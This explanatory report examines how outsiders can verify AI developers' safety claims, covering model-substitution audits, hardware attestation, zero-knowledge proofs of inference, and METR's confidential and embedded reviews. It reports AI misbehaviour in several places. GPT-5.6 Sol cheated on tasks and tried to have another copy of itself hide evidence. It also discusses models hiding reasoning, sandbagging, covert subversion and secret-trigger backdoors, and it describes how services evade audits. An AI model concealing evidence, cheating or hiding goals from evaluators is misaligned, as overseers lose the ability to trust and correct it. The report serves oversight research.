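Outsiders often cannot repeat a test because its questions are private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* publishes the exact prompt, the software and the limit of a million tokens (pieces of text) per problem, but only 12 of the 338 problems. Outsiders can therefore follow the procedure but cannot reproduce the score, and they have little chance of finding mistakes in the private problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection.

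Long tests can be expensive. Running Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 for each combination of harness and effort setting. All 12 combinations cost about $360,000, which few university researchers could afford.

Testers also risk losing their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited much of the research that reveals weaknesses in models. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied copyrighted work, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

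The group withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers, so readers cannot judge how common suspensions were. Its informal sample also left out people who had been put off such research entirely. Many of those who went ahead chose Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account.

### Protecting good-faith testers

Outside testers also risk being sued under American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. It was unclear how either law applied to testing AI models, and Longpre and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages research. They propose two voluntary commitments for developers.

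The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Testers would have to avoid harming users, protect private data and usually keep a weakness confidential for up to 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role Meta and Anthropic gave themselves in their policies at the time. The company could waive only its own claims, so testers could still face criminal charges.

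The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect testers' accounts. A company's monitoring software may not be able to distinguish researchers from attackers, since both may send the same harmful requests. The group suggests letting universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Critics could still be excluded if companies picked the organisations, so a company could instead offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends.

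In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection for security research to cover academic research on model safety. The group said it was still somewhat unclear which activities were covered.

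## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

Outsiders learned partly from an OpenAI employee that the public version of o3 differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated. Customers seldom get such information. When they send a request to a service named after a model, nothing in the answer proves that the named model wrote it, or that the model is the version described in the system card.

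After testing a model, a company can change it by training it further or by putting new instructions in front of every conversation. It can also store the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, with fewer digits each. This compression, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less capable. Many customers buy access from a company other than the developer, such as Amazon, which offers Meta's Llama models, and that company can make its own changes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine such companies and found that only two disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

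### Comparing two samples of answers

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so even an honest service can answer the same question differently each time. Gao and colleagues therefore compare many answers at once. The auditor chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each, both from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, using the same settings. She then measures how far apart the two samples are with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

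MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. The team generally got the best results by counting the positions at which both answers have the same token or character. Suppose two trusted answers match in 10 positions on average, two service answers match in 14, and a trusted answer matches a service answer in 9. The distance is then 10 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the service ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

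Two samples of answers from the same model will usually be some distance apart by chance. To find out how far, the auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new samples and calculates the distance again. She repeats this, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random splits in which the distance is at least as large as the original distance. If three of the 1,000 splits reach it, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

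In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services, each offering one of four Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They counted a service as different only if its answers differed both from Meta's full-precision weights and from a commonly accepted 16-bit version. Eleven services differed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance.

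Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all four of its services passed. The paper discloses this. The team also published its code and about a million answers, so others can repeat the analysis.

Passing the test is fairly weak evidence that a model is unchanged, because the test misses some kinds of compression. In simulations, it always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but detected the 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. Failing the test doesn't show why a model differs, either. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. This doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, since its answers seemed less varied than the originals, which a change of settings might explain.

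### Substitution and ordinary settings

Later work has tried to distinguish model swaps from harmless changes in settings. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a substituted model in 78% of trials and a small change in temperature in only 8%. But it flagged the right model in 61% of trials when the service had changed how much reasoning the model did. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that companies also choose default system prompts and limits on word choice, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a service with a single reference setup can mistake any of these for a swap.

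A dishonest company can also make a swap harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes services that recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model, or that mix the advertised model's answers with a cheaper model's. Mixing works well against a test based on MMD, which is the square of a difference between averages. If a company swaps one answer in ten, the average moves a tenth as far as it would in a complete swap, so the MMD is a hundredth as large and the auditor would need far more answers to detect the swap.

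The biggest obstacle for readers of system cards is the lack of a trusted copy of the model to compare against. Outsiders can download Llama's weights but not those of GPT or Claude. They can still check a reseller by comparing its service with the developer's own. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed detectably from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) attempts a check using only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display.

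An outsider can check the developer itself by comparing the model's current answers with answers saved earlier, which can reveal an unannounced update. This comparison cannot show that the first public version was the one described in the system card, because the outsider has no answers from the tested checkpoint.

### Fingerprints and secure chips

A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a hash of the weights. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the string, so the hash can identify the weights without revealing them.

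Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that software makers already use hashes in this way. Many programs now have reproducible builds, which means anyone who follows the published recipe gets exactly the same file and can confirm this by comparing hashes. AI models have no such fixed identity, so the "Model 4.5" a customer uses today may differ from tomorrow's.

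The comparison has a limit. A programmer can rebuild a program from its source code, but hardly anyone could retrain a leading AI model to see whether the same weights come out. A published hash also doesn't prove that a service is running the weights it identifies. For that, a developer could use a secure chip, which keeps its contents private even from the owner of the computer and can sign statements about what it is running. The full procedure, called hardware attestation, would work like this:

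1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights.
2. A secure chip loads the weights, the test questions and the grading program, and calculates a hash of each.
3. The chip runs the test and signs the score together with the hashes, using a key protected by the hardware.
4. Once the model is on sale, the service's chips sign the hash of the weights they are running.
5. A customer or auditor verifies the signatures and compares the hashes.

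*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests in this kind of hardware, without the developer revealing its weights or the auditor revealing its questions. The result is stronger evidence than a company attestation, which is only a formal statement by the developer, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The paper cites BadRAM, a practical attack that interferes with how secure hardware addresses memory. Developers have their own reason to adopt such hardware, which Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

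The hashes also have to match exactly. If a developer tests the full-precision weights and then sells a compressed version, the hashes will differ even if the compression does no harm. The developer would have to repeat the test on the compressed version, but customers need results for that version anyway.

Tang proposes that developers publish a hash of every version they deploy and record the system card's tests in secure hardware, with complete transcripts. They would also place a copy of the model in escrow and commit to releasing it on a set date or under a set condition, such as when public models pose more risk than it does in every category the developer tracks. Anyone could then confirm that the released model matches its published hash and replay the tests. The model might be obsolete by then, but a developer that expects this check has less reason to misreport its results.

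### Proving where an answer came from

Cryptography offers a way to check a service without trusting a chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *zkComposer* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a company runs a customer's request through its secret weights and returns the answer with a proof. To build the proof, the company expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations that only a correct run satisfies. The customer's computer can check the proof with far less computation than it would need to run the model.

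The difficulty has been the computation needed to make the proofs. Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that one system had needed 41 minutes to produce a proof for a single prediction by a small image classifier, and they considered such methods impractical for language models. But zkLLM, a system also published in 2024, could handle language models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights), according to *Sable* (2026).

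In early November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts. This design uses only part of the network for each token, which in Maverick is about 17 billion of about 400 billion parameters. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

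| Step | Cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Preparing the weights | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics chip |
| Extra computing | 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary use |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |

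These are Anthropic's own measurements, but the code is public, so others can repeat them. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds. The start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable can handle 16,000 tokens at once, compared with FlashProve's limit of 1,024.

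FlashProve is not yet ready for use with commercial chatbots. Ordinary services use arithmetic with rounding and choose tokens partly at random, while FlashProve covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always picks the most likely token. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or allow some mismatches, and a proof that allows mismatches does not establish how the text was produced. Customers also need to get the model's fingerprint from someone other than the service they are checking, and to check that the proof covers the whole reply.

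A developer could use the same technique to prove a test result. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove the answers to 60 multiple-choice questions in about ten minutes, if each question took a 1,024-token request. Anyone could then check the answers against the fingerprint and work out the score. But FlashProve hides only the weights, so the checker must see the questions, and OpenAI keeps the 60 questions in its biology test private. Tests of agents are also far too long to prove this way. Astra, for example, worked for 29 hours on its first browser attack.

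Hiding the weights is essential for closed models. *Sable* describes a rival system that does not hide them. About 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve has to prepare the weights again after about 16 million requests. A follow-up design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), hides the weights again in every proof, so repeated use would not expose them. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

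Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *IMMACULATE* that a company could also save money by proving only some of its answers. If the company swaps the model in 1% of requests, an auditor who demands proofs for 300 random requests has about a 95% chance of catching it, provided it cannot predict which requests she will choose. With FlashProve's overhead, proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7 to 9% to the company's chip time. That seems affordable, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a workshop on verifying AI, notes that such proofs would also help developers guard against tampering by insiders.

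### Same weights, different behaviour

Even a perfect match between fingerprints doesn't check the safeguards around a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presumably have the same weights but come with different safeguards. xAI blamed a code change for Grok's antisemitic posts, and that change would not have altered a hash of Grok's weights. A developer could also publish hashes of its filters and system prompt, but these would only show customers that something had changed, not what.

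The test itself may also be poor. A secure chip would sign the misleadingly high R-Judge score of a program that always answers "unsafe".

A signed result also doesn't rule out selective reporting. A developer could run a safety test on many versions in secure hardware, much as Meta tried many private variants on Chatbot Arena, then release the version with the best score and publish only that result, with a valid signature. Preregistration would make this harder, but outsiders would still not know about tests that the developer had run on other machines and left out of its plan. They would need access to the company's staff or internal records to find those tests.

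## Reviews by outsiders who are given confidential information

Developers sometimes show internal records to outside reviewers, who promise to keep the records secret and then publish their conclusions. METR, the non-profit that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, has reviewed several OpenAI and Anthropic documents this way. Readers of such a review get the judgement of someone who has seen more than they can, but they have to trust the reviewer, who has to trust much of what the developer says.

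### How a review runs

The developer and the reviewer first agree on what the review will cover, which may be a whole risk report, one section of it or the method behind one experiment. The reviewer signs a non-disclosure agreement, gets access to documents or models, asks questions and drafts its findings. The developer checks the draft for confidential material before publication.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives dates for these steps. Anthropic's report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, where sabotage means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. On 11 February Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft with its proposed redactions. The team discussed it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and asked for more information on over two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic a draft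 review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. The next day METR submitted reviews of both versions for the confidentiality check, and it published the reviews on 12 March.

By then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks. The review could improve Anthropic's account of the risk, but it came too late to affect the decision to release Opus 4.6.

### Access to the model, information and time

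*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to work.

Their term "black-box access" can include more than the public gets, such as the model's raw chain of thought and versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. Testers can use those probabilities to see directly how likely an answer is, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. They may also be able to train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. White-box access extends to all of the model's internal activity.

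Outside reviewers can use information about the training data, the tools and settings the model will have when it is in use, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. A developer can reveal more or less about each. For its tests, for example, it might give only yes-or-no statements about the results, also explain its methods, or hand over the full reports and transcripts.

Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With one to three weeks, testers usually have to rely on existing methods and may not have time to repeat a test that failed.

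Charnock and colleagues combine the different kinds of access into three levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, including versions without refusals or filters | Adds word probabilities, filter responses and further training | White-box |
| Information | Outline of training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds the methods behind internal tests and the model's settings in use | Adds full internal reports, transcripts and details of datasets |
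| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

More of one kind of access does not fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when it sees a secret trigger is very hard to find with prompts alone, even for a tester who has the entire training dataset. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within reach for leading developers. They found no case of outside evaluators using white-box access on a closed model, but they worked from public reports, and developers may sometimes provide more access than those reports mention.

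### What METR saw and could not check

Only the developer knows some of the facts that affect a test result. For example, if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to make its written reasoning look innocent, METR could not have relied on that reasoning to tell whether the model was deliberately underperforming. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", which asked the company to confirm assumptions behind the evaluation. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

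These answers were company attestations, and the public could not examine them closely because METR's report left out details and exact wording. Sato, of METR, wrote that none of the report's redactions affected its conclusions or tone.

METR (2025) had a narrower task when it reviewed OpenAI's preparations for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI intended to let anyone download this model, so attackers could train it further for harmful purposes. OpenAI did such training itself, in biology and cybersecurity, to see whether the model would reach the High category of its safety framework. To review this method, METR saw a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from another model that OpenAI had trained in the same way.

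OpenAI set the limits of the review. METR's recommendations had to concern catastrophic risks, either improve elicitation or add tests, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. One of METR's requests was for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores and reran every model.

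OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. It first replied that it weighed test results, threat models and safeguards together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that OpenAI set them before it saw the results. The GPT-6 Astra card, published almost a year later, still leaves the rating to OpenAI's judgement.

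Anthropic showed METR more for its review of the company's first report on sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic provided, including the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions, but it could publish only the questions and not the answers.

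In one checklist answer, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is good evidence that questions from outsiders can lead a developer to correct its account. It also means that a checklist answer can be wrong even when the developer is cooperating, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's answers on GPT-5.

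METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence that the answers were accurate. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. Those estimates and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redacted material that METR considered important to its assessment.

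METR agreed that the risk was low. It was less sure than Anthropic that the company's tests would reveal bad motives, because a model might have them, or recognise that it is being tested, without writing so. METR was reassured partly by the limited abilities of Opus 4, and that reassurance weakens as models improve.

In its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6, METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and judged that publishing them would have had some downside for the company without adding much to what the public knew about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one.

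METR's review also made public some facts that Anthropic had shared privately. A scan of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them, though Anthropic staff then did a basic check of those. An experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. Learning this made METR slightly less worried about hidden side tasks but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in other experiments.

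Both the sabotage report and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. After contacting these five again, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

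In March METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, though it worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrected this, because Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question. Only 15 employees had given the answer that Anthropic attributed to all 16, an error that an outsider with only the published report could not have found.

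Even with a correct count, the survey would have been weak evidence, because its most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same option as one who put it at 1%. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion of "very low" risk based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own test results and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. By then the model had been in public use for months, so Anthropic could not have had this last piece of evidence at release.

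In June 2026 METR needed confidential information to interpret its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The test estimated the length of software tasks that Sol could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted Sol's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. It concluded, partly from scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

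OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR mentioned these incidents almost 12 weeks before OpenAI published its account of Sol's notes. They may not be the cases OpenAI described, since press reports say it discovered the notes on 9 July. METR warned that future models might become better at avoiding detection, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems. Some developers have let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in March 2026 METR reported on a three-week exercise of this kind at Anthropic.

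### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

METR's agreements gave developers varying rights over its publications. The developers had the least control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| METR publication | Developers' rights | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | Review and approval | METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper |
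| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Review before publication | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor criticism |
| Review of the February risk report, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Review and approval | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Approval of non-public information only | Some supporting details removed |

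The reported changes are small, but METR warned readers not to treat the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Even if a company never uses its veto, a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid one. Anthropic reduced this problem in the two 2026 reviews by letting METR say publicly that the reviews were under way. If Anthropic had vetoed either one, outsiders could have noticed that it never appeared.

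For the Frontier Risk Report, four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information could be published, and METR then wrote the public report. A company could withdraw at any time before giving that approval, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

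METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had affected its judgement. It required a fairly strong reason to challenge a redaction, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes the report less useful to a customer choosing between them.

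### Government testers

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. In December 2024 they published a joint report on OpenAI's o1. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes access to several versions of their safeguard classifiers, along with details of how the classifiers worked, their known weaknesses and the scores they produced. Testers with this information can look for specific gaps instead of guessing which prompts might get past the classifiers.

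Government testers can also design their own tests. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra and saw attacks on outside targets that OpenAI's honeypot test had not revealed.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published guidance on outside evaluators in July. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain and the United States.

### The case for secrecy

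Developers have good reasons to limit what they show and to whom. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out its size and design. Testers who work with several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. For the public, misuse is a more serious concern. A list of a filter's weaknesses or instructions for removing a model's refusals would help attackers.

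Attackers may also target the reviewers. METR reported in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that attackers had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

These risks are a reason to arrange access carefully more than a reason to refuse it. A developer can let testers analyse a model through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers. It can give them temporary accounts, record what they do, and show them the most sensitive documents only on its premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. These precautions take up staff time that a company also needs when it is preparing a release.

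Secrecy might also make developers more willing to look for problems, since a company that had to publish every embarrassing result might run fewer tests. Confidential review lets the company show a bad result to an expert without publishing all of it. Reviewers can also give companies credit for candour. OpenAI detected and reported Sol's cheating and concealment, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. But reviewers need to know which tests a company ran to distinguish one that tested thoroughly and found few problems from one that hardly looked.

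The need for some secrecy doesn't justify withholding everything. In an article summarised by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means withholding details such as dangerous biological data and successful jailbreaks. OpenAI had a less obvious reason to withhold its thresholds for a High rating from METR, which was already working under a non-disclosure agreement.

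### Standards for outside reviews

AEF-1, a standard published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), it covers independence, access and transparency, and METR's staff contributed to it. Under the standard, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are asked about. Where relevant, they should also see the system prompt, information about training, the developer's earlier results and known weaknesses. If users can train the model further, evaluators should be able to do so too.

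Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and an evaluator could both accept the standard and still disagree about what counts as "sufficient" access.

Brundage and colleagues are concerned with how much confidence readers should have in a finished audit. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
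|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | The peak of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all leading models |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on company statements and assess company-wide risks more fully | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
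| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this description, METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are at about AAL-1. METR read internal documents but relied on Anthropic's answers and examined only some of the company's risks. The Frontier Risk Report has one feature of AAL-2, because METR looked at how each company used its models internally instead of assessing a single release. But the report still depended heavily on information the companies chose to provide.

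A high access level does not guarantee a high assurance level. A reviewer with white-box access to one model could say a lot about that model but little about whether the company follows its own safety framework.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions change. In METR's pilot review, Anthropic's report similarly defined which later models its conclusion would cover, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 was among them.

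### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

An auditor paid by the company it examines may fear losing a client. METR avoids this by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments and evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do give it access to models and tokens for using them. METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs companies to give it access to unreleased models.

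METR's list of evaluation reports reflects this dependence. All 12 reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models involved a partnership with a developer. The three without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

Developers also decide when to ask for a review and whom to ask. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones "where appropriate". A developer could submit only its strongest arguments or stop inviting a harsh reviewer. However, Anthropic continued working with METR after METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that autumn.

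Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and use standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. Some contributors to the proposal work at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from greater demand for audits but would also come under the new body's supervision.

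## Evaluators who work inside the companies

In most of its reviews, METR read what a developer sent and asked questions about it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work on a developer's premises and systems. Someone working inside a company may find problems that nobody thought to include in a document for review. By late November both companies had announced arrangements, which gave their evaluators quite different rights.

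### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling on the AI industry to slow down. In it he argued for placing outside evaluators within the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable choice, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to place outside evaluators within his company. He promised them "employee-like access", a phrase critics have since used to criticize OpenAI.

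The two companies then had to agree with evaluators on what the evaluators could publish. In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared leaking trade secrets. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a later Reuters story carried by CNA, cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another source said the main difficulty was that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

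On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR also wants the right to tell readers whether a developer has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. Readers would then at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

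### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

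Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. This gives METR much more freedom to publish than it had in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, when the company had a general veto.

CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. UA.News lists the same three subjects as grounds for redaction. Both accounts could be right, since an evaluator who works alongside employees may learn about a model's architecture without access to the files. The limit on architecture could matter, for example, to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could reason without showing it in its written chain of thought, because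 the evaluator may need to know how the model is built.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in the second tier.

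SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that also tested GPT-6 Astra, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. This is a cautious way to start, but the prospect of more access and freedom also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid antagonising Anthropic in the review. Anthropic is working on a further arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

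### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It described these as a first phase and connected them to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. Each organisation has a particular task and receives the access that OpenAI considers necessary for it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what that access may include, such as model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible.

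The terms for Apollo are the best documented. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. They will assess four claims, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
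2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo needs to be inside the company to check the third claim. Outsiders can try to provoke subversion in a public model, but only OpenAI has records of what its unreleased models did while employees were using them. For the first claim, Apollo will be able to study the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards, and to question checkpoints from the middle of training. If training had rewarded a model for hiding errors, as in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol's notes, Apollo could look for those rewards directly instead of inferring them from the finished model's behaviour.

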